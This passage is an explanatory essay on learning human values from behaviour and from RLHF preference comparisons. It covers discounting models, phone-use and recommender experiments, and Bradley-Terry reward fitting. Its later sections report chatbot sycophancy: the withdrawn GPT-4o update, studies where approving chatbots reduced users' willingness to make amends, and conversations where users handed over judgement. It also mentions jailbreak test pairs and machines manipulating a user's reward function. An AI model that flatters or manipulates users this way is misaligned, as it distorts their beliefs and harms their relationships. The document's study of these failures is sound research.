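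Looking inside a person might help an AI distinguish between motives that lead to the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. She might call his bet because she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might call because she wants to flatter him by losing, and his confidence convinces her that his hand is even better. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show which calculation she performed, but only to someone who already knew what its variables stood for. Neuroscientists would face the same difficulty with a brain.

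The theorem is compatible with a layer account of valuing, since it implies only that behaviour can't identify the inner state without a further assumption. On a surface account, there is no hidden state to identify, but the choice of which dispositions count as valuing takes the place of that assumption.

Without an assumption about error, a company also can't distinguish pleasing Mara from manipulating her. Suppose she watched videos on 20 nights out of 30, a gap of about 0.7, and now watches on 27 because the company introduced autoplay. Either the videos became more rewarding by 1.5, or autoplay strengthened her urge to watch by 1.5. An engineer who assumes that she always acts rationally must accept the first explanation, however the company brought about the change. Armstrong and Mindermann define a machine as overriding someone's reward function when it puts her in a situation where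 her own behaviour serves that reward badly. This definition makes sense only if she can make mistakes.

Assuming that people make mistakes is also dangerous. If a machine is confident that it knows what Mara values and that she acts on those values poorly, it could score better by taking the decision away from her.

### Models of people who choose badly

Engineers can model the specific ways people make mistakes instead of treating those mistakes as random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) begins with someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this smoker perfectly and still miss what the smoker values. The paper therefore allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a bias in which the value of a reward drops steeply over the first short delay and more gradually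 after that. Someone with this bias takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On the thirtieth day, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

The examples are walks on a small map. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. She is "naive" because she didn't foresee that the donuts would tempt her more when she was close to them. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Given a route, the program calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, strength of discounting and randomness.

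The theory gives another account of Mara's thirty evenings. Suppose a video is worth 7.2 and she enjoys it at once, while reading is worth 10 but most of the benefit comes a day later, and she divides the worth of anything by one plus the delay in days. At eleven o'clock the video counts for 7.2 and reading for 10/2, or 5. The gap is 2.2 in favour of videos, which fits the log, although she values reading by 2.8 more. Two days earlier, the video would have counted for 7.2/3, or 2.4, and reading for 10/4, or 2.5, so she would have planned to read. Unlike a simple preference for videos, this account implies that Mara plans to read and then abandons her plans. If she carries the phone to the kitchen at eight in the evening, she is doing what Beth does.

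In one test, Evans and his co-authors showed their program and 50 people a walker who visited the donut shop twice and reached the café once, by the long route. A model without the bias infers that the walker prefers donuts and treats the café visit as random. The new program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café, and 54% of the people thought so too. With a margin of 7 points, that 54% is compatible with an even split, so the test mainly shows that people don't just count visits.

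Background knowledge made a large difference. The 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café twice rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's detour. People without this background more often suggested that she didn't know about a closer donut shop, or liked the second one better. The walkers were invented, so comparing the judges with the program can't show whether either was right about what someone values. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human guesses as a priority.

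Their program can recover a preference for the café because they decided in advance that the undiscounted value is the real preference and the extra weight given to the present is an error. This assumption fits Mara and the smoker but fits Huckleberry Finn poorly. He sets off in the canoe planning to hand Jim over, then abandons the plan when the moment comes. His behavior follows the same pattern as Alice's, so a program built on this theory could easily infer that Huck really wanted to turn Jim in and gave way to temptation.

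A program might instead learn how people err. Shah and others proposed this in 2019, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Armstrong and Mindermann call the work a promising first try, but say it relies on two assumptions: that people are close to noisily rational, and that the program can learn how they plan from examples in which it already knows the reward. The program might watch Mara find the quickest way to the dentist, learn how she tends to go wrong, and then correct for this when it studies her evenings. This works only if she makes the same kinds of mistakes in both settings, and she may plan a bus journey perfectly well yet be unable to put the phone down at one in the morning.

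Other researchers explain biases as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and computing power. On this approach, the error is whatever Mara would have done differently if thinking had cost her nothing. That might explain why she picks a mediocre video from a list of hundreds. It doesn't obviously explain why she watches another one after she has already concluded that she should sleep. (Some models divide the user into an impulsive system and a reflective one, and their designers must then decide which of the two to serve.)

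*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) treats bad choices as a stage that people pass through. It studies an observer who watches someone still learning to act well and tries to infer her reward. In one version, the learner is "no-regret", which roughly means that her average shortfall, compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight, shrinks towards zero. In the other, her choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern that is best for her. The paper proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that no guarantee is possible in other settings.

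This is a reasonable model of a beginner at chess, whose early blunders are weak evidence of whether she wants to win. In this model, an error is behavior that fades with practice, but Mara's watching doesn't fade. If she still chooses videos on 27 nights out of 30 after a year, an observer who assumes she has learned successfully will conclude that she has found what she wanted.

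## How often do people act against what they value?

Nobody can tell from a log of Mara's evenings whether she rejects her own desire to watch the next video. But researchers can ask people what they think of their own behaviour, or let them decide in advance how they will behave, and then compare this with what they do. How often the two differ matters to anyone who builds a system that learns from behaviour. If people act against their values only occasionally, such a system would be wrong about Mara's late nights but right about most of what most people do.

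### A week of desires

Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, asked 205 adults in and around the German city of Würzburg to carry a handheld device for a week. When the device beeped, at seven random moments a day, participants reported any desire they felt then or had felt in the past half hour, how strong it was, whether they had tried to resist it, and whether they had acted on it at least to some extent. They also rated how much it conflicted with their personal goals, from 0 to 4. They reported 7,827 desires, nearly half of them to eat, sleep or drink.

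People rated 53% of these desires as not conflicting with their goals at all, and about 20% as "quite" or "highly" conflicting. They tried to resist 42% of them. They acted on about 70% of the desires they didn't try to resist, and presumably lacked the opportunity to act on the rest. They acted on about 17% of the desires they did try to resist. The table applies these rates to 100 desires.

| | Acted on | Not acted on |
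|---|---|---|
| Tried to resist | 7 | 35 |
| Didn't try to resist | 40 | 18 |

If an observer saw only the 47 desires that people acted on and assumed they were content to act on all of them, the observer would be wrong about at least 7, or 15%. The true figure could be higher, because people sometimes act on a desire that conflicts with their goals without resisting it. But most of the 40 in the bottom row were probably harmless. Eating a slice of cake is not in itself a lapse, and Wenzel et al. (2026) note in *Beyond Resistance* that, according to recent theories, a desire poses a self-control problem only when it conflicts with a goal.

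Hofmann and colleagues define conflict as the perception that there is "some reason not to enact the desire". This is close to Street's language, but a person can see reasons both for and against doing something. In the supplementary data to *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist* (Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister, 2012), people tried to resist 61% of their desires to sleep, compared with 44% of their desires to eat. Hardly anyone disowns the desire to sleep. These people probably had work to do, and so had to choose between two things they valued. The 47% of desires with some conflict therefore include many that nobody disowned. Asking whether the person also saw any reason *for* acting on the desire would have helped to distinguish the tired office worker from Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

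The ratings do support Watson's claim that the strength of a desire is a poor guide to whether someone values its object. The correlation between a desire's strength and how much it conflicted with the person's goals was almost exactly zero. But when people tried to resist their desires, they gave in to about 26% of the strongest, which the scale labelled "irresistible", and about 11% of the weakest.

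People who scored high on a questionnaire about self-control didn't resist their desires more often than others. They resisted less, and they reported weaker desires and less conflict. Hofmann and colleagues infer that such people mostly keep away from temptation, as Beth does when she takes the long route around the donut shop. Their behaviour may then be quite good evidence of what they value, because they have arranged their lives to make it so. (Nearly three quarters of the sample were university students, whose days may be easier to arrange than most people's.)

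### Hours on the phone

Counting desires gives a biscuit the same weight as a whole evening of videos. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, measured time instead. In the spring of 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and had them install an app that recorded their app use. The 1,933 people in the final analysis averaged 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

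These economists say someone has a self-control problem if she uses an app more today than she would have chosen in advance. To measure this, they let a random 60% of the participants set daily time limits on their apps. Any change to a limit took effect only the next day, though most people could postpone the limit itself, sometimes after a wait of up to 20 minutes. Over 12 weeks, people with access to the limits used the six apps for 22 minutes (16%) less per day than people without access. Nobody paid participants to set limits, and 78% of the people with access still had limits tight enough to matter in the last three weeks.

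Allcott and colleagues attribute a larger share of use, 31%, to self-control problems. This figure depends on a second experiment, in which they paid a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the three weeks of payments. Between three and six weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 12 minutes a day below the control group's. Using the apps less therefore seems to make people want them less later. If self-control problems disappeared, people would use the apps less, then want them less, and so use them even less. In the economists' model, use eventually falls by 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of 153 minutes. The model assumes, among other things, that habits fade at a constant rate. It also assumes that the limits removed the whole self-control problem, which probably makes the estimate too low.

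If the limits had been strictly applied to people's earlier use, they would have cut it by 53 minutes a day across all apps. The actual reduction was much smaller, mainly because people postponed their limits. A record of these postponements would be as ambiguous as a record of viewing.

People also differ more than averages show. When Allcott and colleagues asked participants about their phone use over the past three weeks, 42% said they had used their phone about the right amount. Most thought their phone made their life better, and 19% thought it made their life worse. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief that returns to the experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Mara would probably be in the second group. A system designed as if everyone were like her would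 be just as wrong about the first group as a system that treated every click as a sign of what people value would be about her.

The brief adds that people can use a product more than they would like and still benefit a lot from it. It estimates that self-control problems cost American users roughly $20 billion a year in total, while estimates of the yearly benefit from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. These sums measure what people would pay, not what they judge they have reason to do, but they count against treating all of Mara's viewing as a mistake.

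The data are from 2020, and short videos of the kind Mara watches have become much more popular since. The participants were volunteers. Reweighting the sample to resemble the American population raises the estimate, but Allcott and colleagues expect the limits would have had less effect if the surveys hadn't guided people through setting them.

Setting a limit is better evidence of valuing than complaining about one's phone, because it involves accepting a means to an end, as Mara does when she leaves her phone in the kitchen. But a limit on videos shows only what she wants less of. About 12 of the 22 minutes that people saved went to other apps on the same phone. Mara could lock the video app and play a puzzle game instead, so the limit wouldn't be evidence that she values reading.

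People don't always stand by a choice they made in advance, as Huck's planned betrayal of Jim shows, so it matters what the participants thought later. Those with access to the limits reported a smaller gap between their actual and ideal phone use, and were more inclined to say that their phone made their life better. Their overall well-being improved only very slightly, which may have been chance. The payments did improve well-being slightly, mostly because people could concentrate better, but neither treatment clearly affected happiness, anxiety or depression. This wouldn't surprise a constructivist, because Mara's reason to go to bed on time doesn't depend on whether it makes her happier.

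### What Twitter's ranking picked

Many platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, which includes clicks, replies and time spent looking. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten such reactions, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether users wanted what the algorithm chose for them. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users saw the two sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

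Overall, they rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings are spread). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet picked by the algorithm would be rated above a recent one about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than recent ones, so the algorithm's pick would be rated higher only about 45 times in 100. The political tweets it picked were also considerably angrier.

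Overall, ranking by engagement agreed weakly with what users said they wanted, and the clearest conflict was over politics, though neither difference was large. The experiment doesn't show how often any one user acted against her own wishes, because Milli and colleagues compared two ways of choosing tweets, not each user's clicks with her ratings. The finding that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline comes from Twitter's own tests.

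The survey question is about what users want. A user who enjoys watching strangers argue but thinks it's a waste of time could honestly answer yes or no. The answers Milli and colleagues collected were therefore more considered than clicks, but they weren't clearly judgements about reasons.

They also built a third timeline for each user from the ten tweets that user had rated highest. It contained less anger and less political hostility, but most of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. This is no reason to think the ratings misrepresent what users want, because some people may value attacks on their opponents, and a system that served their values faithfully would keep showing them such attacks.

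### Recommending what people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built and compared two recommenders. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then trained models to predict both answers from the person's reactions to other articles. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts, and each received one recommendation from a set of ten unseen articles. In one of the three conditions, the recommendation was random. In the other two, participants got the article that the models predicted they would most want to read, either actually or ideally.

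The main comparison covers the 2,504 people whose actual and ideal preferences would have led to different recommendations. Participants could choose either the recommended article or a random one from the set. When the recommendation matched their actual preferences, 52% chose it, and when it matched their ideal preferences, 40% did. Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, and rated the experience on a seven-point scale.

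| Average rating | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed reading the article | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

For example, the ideal recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the actual one was more likely to suggest a story about a celebrity paternity scandal. People enjoyed the first kind of article less but felt better about having read it. A company that judged its recommender by clicks would keep recommending the scandals. It might lose a little money, since participants said they would pay $2.19 a month for the ideal service and $1.84 for the actual one. But those payments were hypothetical, and even the ideal service was rated only around the middle of the scale for leaving people better off.

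Khambatta and colleagues picked the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal preferences for them diverged, but the models would still have recommended the same article to half of the 898 people in the training sample, whichever preference they used. The other half would have got a different article depending on the preference used. On a 100-point scale, their actual desire to read the ideal recommendation was only about 4 points lower than for the actual one, while their ideal desire to read it was about 15 points higher. These people would have given up little by following their ideals. The models weren't very accurate, though, and a recommender that better predicted what people actually wanted might have found articles that were harder to give up.

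Both models learned from self-reports, since even the answers to "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" don't record what anyone read. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of self-report, then tests both against a choice.

### A wish to look disciplined

Khambatta and colleagues describe an ideal preference as one that people "desire to hold". This is a desire about a desire, as in Lewis's account of valuing, and it has the same weakness. The man who wishes, for his wife's sake, that he liked opera might well say he would ideally want to read an opera review. Someone else might give that answer because she likes to think of herself as cultured. Readers' ratings afterwards don't rule this out, because she could also report feeling better off for having done something cultured.

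The phone limits are harder to explain in this way. Some participants may have set their first limits to please the researchers, who had encouraged them to, but most kept the limits for weeks after the last survey, when they had less reason to impress anybody. On average, participants also gave up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits, in an exercise where they knew their choices might take effect. A person might still do all this to *feel* disciplined. But if she judges that she has reason to be disciplined, she values discipline, and her limits express that value even if she doesn't much care what she does with the time.

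Reports of conflict also depend on who is reporting. Hofmann and colleagues asked 69 outsiders to rate how problematic each type of desire is for the average person. Participants who scored high on perfectionism reported more conflict, although the outsiders' ratings didn't show their desires to be detectably more problematic. Participants with a strong sense of entitlement reported less conflict, although their desires were, if anything, slightly more problematic. Perfectionists may judge that they have more reasons to hold back, or they may just hate to fall short, and the ratings fit either explanation. The differences were small, around a fifth of a point or less on a scale from 0 to 4. But if a system gave less weight to desires that people reported more conflict about, it would give a perfectionist's desires less weight than an entitled person's, even when both wanted the same thing.

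## What do comparisons between AI answers record?

Developers who train chatbots rely heavily on comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two answers to the same request. Comparisons seem to be a better source of valuings than a log of what people watch, because the rater has to look at both answers and can think before choosing. But the rater may be choosing on behalf of someone else or following someone else's rules, and the record usually contains only the pick.

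### From a pick to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses such picks to train a chatbot. Engineers start with a language model that has learned to continue text and to imitate example answers. They collect many thousands of picks between its answers and fit a reward model to them. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores each one, and a training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

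The scores usually come from the Bradley-Terry formula, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) notes is also called the Boltzmann-rational model. This is the rule that turned Mara's thirty evenings into a gap of 2.2. It sets the odds that a rater picks one answer over another at e^gap, where the gap is the first answer's score minus the second's.

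Suppose Mara asks a chatbot whether it matters that she stays up watching videos. One answer praises her self-awareness and tells her she deserves time to unwind. The other says she is losing sleep and suggests leaving the phone in another room. A hundred raters compare the two, and 70 pick the flattering one. To fit the scores, a program adds up a penalty for each pick. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the answer the rater picked. If the two scores are equal, the penalties add up to 69.3. If the flattering answer scores 2 higher, they add up to 72.7, because the formula gives the 30 dissenting picks a low probability. The total is smallest, at 61.1, when the gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

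The gap is 0.85 whether all 70 raters simply enjoyed the flattery and would have admitted that the other answer was more useful to Mara, or all 70 thought about it and judged that encouragement would do her more good than a warning. The data don't include the raters' reasons, and adding more raters wouldn't reveal them, just as recording more evenings wouldn't have explained Mara's viewing log.

Engineers usually have a great many pairs of answers, with only one or a few picks for each pair, so the reward model has to learn which features of the text go with being picked. If praise is one of those features, the model will also give high scores to praise in answers to requests that no rater saw.

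Training can then turn a majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers. Engineers usually penalise the language model for drifting too far from the model they started with, and they weight this penalty by a number, k. At the best compromise between score and penalty, the odds of the flattering answer against the plain one are the starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/k). If the original model gave both answers equally often and k is 1, the trained model flatters 70% of the time, the same share as the raters who preferred flattery. If k is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 4,800, and the 30 raters who preferred the plain answer have almost no influence on what the chatbot writes.

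Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model. Since training should change the odds by a factor of e^(gap/k), the gap in scores must equal k times the logarithm of that factor. Engineers can put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the scores, then adjust the language model itself until the formula fits the raters' picks. As Smart and colleagues note, the method still learns from preference datasets. The 70 picks have no reasons attached, whichever method is used.

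### Three jobs that produce the same data

The meaning of a rater's pick depends on the question she was asked. A paid rater, for example, might apply a guideline that favours answers that don't name a dose for a medicine. She may think the rule is silly and want to know the dose herself, but she marks down an answer that names it because that is her job. She is like Foot's letter-writer, who knows the rule of etiquette without embracing it. Her pick expresses a judgement about what the guideline requires. If it shows that anyone values cautious answers, it is the people who wrote the guideline, and even they may have been settling a dispute between lawyers and product managers.

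Other raters judge what would be good for someone else. For HH-RLHF, a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Such a rater can often tell which recipe has the right oven temperature, but it is harder for her to tell whether Mara needs comfort or a push. That depends on what Mara values, and the rater has read perhaps two sentences from her. The rater has to guess, and her guess is influenced by what she would want in Mara's place. She can make this judgment without caring whether Mara sleeps, just as someone can think a life of meditation is good without valuing it.

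Users who click thumbs-up judge on their own behalf. Of the three, this kind of feedback is the closest to Mara's own attitudes. But a thumbs-up isn't a comparison, since she has seen only one answer. She might click it because the answer solved her problem or made her laugh, or to say thank you.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles that raters' judgements can play. Raters can extend the designers' own judgements, supply independent evidence about some fact, or have authority to decide as representatives of the wider population. If raters extend the designers' judgements, a rater who ignores the company's guideline has made an error, and the company can reasonably correct or discard her picks. If they supply evidence, disagreement suggests that the question is hard. If they have authority, discarding the dissenters' picks is like throwing out votes. Coyne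 complains that developers rarely say which role they have in mind. This matters for whose valuing the scores reflect, because a company that trains its raters to follow a guideline can't then present their agreement as evidence of what the public values.

### When a pick is a judgement about reasons

Comparisons can record judgements as well as wants. Suppose the chatbot shows both answers to Mara herself on a calm Sunday afternoon. She remembers how well she sleeps when the phone is in the kitchen, and picks the plain answer although the other one was nicer to read. She has weighed considerations for and against and reached the kind of judgement Street has in mind, even though it went against one of her wants. A paid rater who picks an answer because it is accurate has also judged that accuracy counts in its favour.

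So some comparisons, perhaps a large share, do express judgements about reasons, and a defender of preference learning can fairly say that the method has been learning from such judgements all along. But nobody labels these comparisons. The dataset stores Mara's Sunday verdict and an irritated tap at one in the morning in the same form, as one answer chosen over another.

She was also comparing two answers rather than two ways to spend an evening. She may have picked the plain answer because it was shorter. Even if she picked it for the advice, her choice doesn't record how much she values sleep. Collecting her reasons too could fill part of this gap, though people sometimes defend choices they never made.

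### Averaging over what nobody recorded

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's pick but is not an input to the reward model. Their main example is an assistant that helps school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and prefer to see something else. Suppose the information is worth −1 unit to the 80% of users who find it a slight nuisance, and 50 units to the other 20%. Showing it is then worth an average of 9.2 units per user. But 80% of users pick the alternative, so a reward model scores the information about 1.4 lower.

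The hidden difference can be something other than income. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count the rater's purpose, the day of the week, and irrational influences on a choice. The attitude behind a pick also fits their definition. If 40 of the 70 raters in Mara's case judged the flattering answer more useful and 30 merely enjoyed it, the reward model combines both groups into one number. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds changes in the rater's state, which can bias picks even when neither answer agrees or disagrees with anyone.

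With more than two answers, the blending follows a known voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins. This can produce odd results. Suppose raters compare a blunt, a friendly and a vague answer to Mara's question. Sixty raters rank them in that order. The other forty dislike bluntness, so they rank friendly first, vague second and blunt last.

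| | Against blunt | Against friendly | Against vague | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Friendly | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Vague | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The friendly answer gets the highest score, although a majority prefers the blunt one to either of the others. If the engineers had left out the vague answer, which nobody puts first, the blunt answer would have won. Raters who understand this also have a reason to lie, because the sixty could make the blunt answer win by claiming to prefer the vague answer to the friendly one.

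Collecting more comparisons can't fix this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of the average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, however many there are. They don't claim that averaging utilities would always be better, and they note that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They do offer a way to detect the problem. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores, and a wide range suggests that raters disagreed because of something the data didn't record. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where raters judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model fitted to the helpful half scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of test pairs built from "jailbreaks", which are requests worded to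 trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A model fitted to the harmless half did so in 4%, and one fitted to both halves, without labels showing which question the raters had answered, did so in 25%. When the researchers scored each answer by the bottom of its range, the best version of their method reduced the 25% to 13%, with a small loss of accuracy about helpfulness. So the method can detect that raters were judging by different criteria. It couldn't show that some of them disowned the pleasure they took in an answer, and if all of them had enjoyed the flattery equally, there would be no disagreement to detect.

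### Do raters reward flattery?

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it agrees with users or flatters them too much. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* summarises the best-known early finding, from a 2023 paper by Mrinank Sharma and others, who found sycophancy in several assistants already in use. They also found that raters in existing preference data were more likely to pick answers that matched a user's views. *Rater State Bias* also describes a later analysis within the Bradley-Terry framework, in which, roughly, training makes a model more sycophantic if, among the answers it would already give, those that endorse the user's view score higher on average. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), earlier studies had found that some sycophantic behaviours grew stronger after training on human feedback, but hadn't traced the whole path from picks to scores to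 behaviour.

The newest evidence suggests a weaker and less consistent preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguish appropriate agreement, as when the user is right, from inappropriate agreement. They used a language model to grade how far each answer in three datasets agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale. In a check on 299 examples, the model's label for whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the majority label from human labellers 92% of the time. The table shows how often the answer raters chose agreed with the user more than the one they rejected.

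| Dataset | Who picked | More | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a project on diverse values | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference appeared where users had made valid factual claims, so agreeing with them was correct. This counts against the popular explanation that raters just like flattery. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a reward model could still wrongly learn from such data to score agreement highly whether or not the user is right.

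The datasets differ most when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid. In these cases, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment annotators preferred the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task partly explains this, since Arena voters pick whatever they personally prefer, while Community Alignment annotators may take more account of values. That fits the difference between approving of an answer for oneself and judging a question with some distance. But the datasets also differ in who the raters were and what they read, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the task. Calling a moral claim invalid is also a judgement, and some raters may have chosen the more agreeable answer because they disagreed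 with the grader, not because they liked flattery.

### The withdrawn update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, so OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The clicks weren't necessarily the main cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

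Before launching the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between side-by-side answers and how they used the model. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' response. It later said that this decision was wrong. OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

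Nothing OpenAI published shows that the users in the trial later regretted their ratings, and some might have defended the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concedes that a single default personality can't capture every preference among 500 million weekly users. So this may not be a case of users wanting flattery and experts knowing better. The case does show that a company can measure approval in several ways, get the same encouraging result each time, and still decide within days that the measurements had missed what it cared about.

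### Advice that people rate highly

Experiments give more detail about why people approve. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat their actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

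People who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants also rated the approving chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. If a company used these ratings as rewards, it would train the chatbot to take people's side.

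These differences are modest. The alternative in the live experiment was a chatbot that always disapproved, and a fair-minded one might have done better than both. Nobody had established that the participants in those live conversations were in the wrong.

Still, the participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair and honest about as often as the other one. If that is how it seemed to them, they probably judged that they had received good advice, unlike Mara, whose desire overrides her judgement when she swipes late at night. Suppose a man asks about a row with his brother because he wants an outside view, and values the friendship more than winning. He rates the answer highly because he mistakenly believes it gives him an outside view. Like Street's traveller, who doesn't know that she needs a plane, he is wrong about his own reasons because he is missing a fact. Removing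 disowned desires from the data would not correct his mistake.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might change their minds if they could see that the chatbot was being sycophantic. They told participants how the chatbot had been set up only after collecting the ratings, so the experiments don't show who would have withdrawn their ratings after learning this.

### Approval and regret in real conversations

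The largest study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers, several of whom work for Anthropic, used Claude models to classify the conversations by three kinds of risk: that a user would form a distorted picture of reality, hand over value judgements to the chatbot, or hand over actions that ought to express the user's own values. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

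Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average, so people tended to approve while they were handing over their judgement. Sharma and colleagues recognise that this might reflect a lasting wish to defer to an adviser rather than a lapse. Users also chose which conversations to rate, and rated each as a whole, so the data can't show whether they would have preferred a different answer at any particular point.

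Some conversations contained signs that the harm had happened. In the December sample, some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Among rated conversations, approval was well below average in those with signs that users had acted against their values in this way or made judgements that weren't really their own. Regret of this kind is one of the signs of valuing, so these people seem to have accepted something in the moment that they didn't endorse later. But the low ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because the classifier found many of these cases by looking for regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up.

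By contrast, users who had taken on false beliefs rated their conversations above average, and most of those in the December sample kept their false beliefs. Suppose a man broke off contact with his sister because the chatbot confirmed his suspicion that she was spying on him. If she wasn't, and he values his family, he had no such reason to break with her. But he would have given the conversation a thumbs-up, and might still do so a year later. Waiting for a more considered rating helps only with mistakes that people eventually discover.

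Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model of the sort that Anthropic trains to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 requests designed to elicit answers in which a chatbot takes over, and collected 32 answers to each. When they used the reward model to select among these, it selected answers that took over about as often as random selection would. The reward model therefore neither reproduced the users' apparent tilt towards such answers nor corrected it.

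### How developers use approval now

Human feedback is still central to training, according to Sharma and colleagues, although developers now add material that AI systems generate from written principles. Developers differ in how they use users' clicks. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training directly on the heart emojis that users attach to a chatbot's messages. It justifies using hearts on the grounds that they are plentiful enough, easy to interpret and correlated with long-term satisfaction. It gives retention and engagement as examples of that satisfaction. Judged by retention, Mara would count as satisfied with her video app, since she comes back every night.

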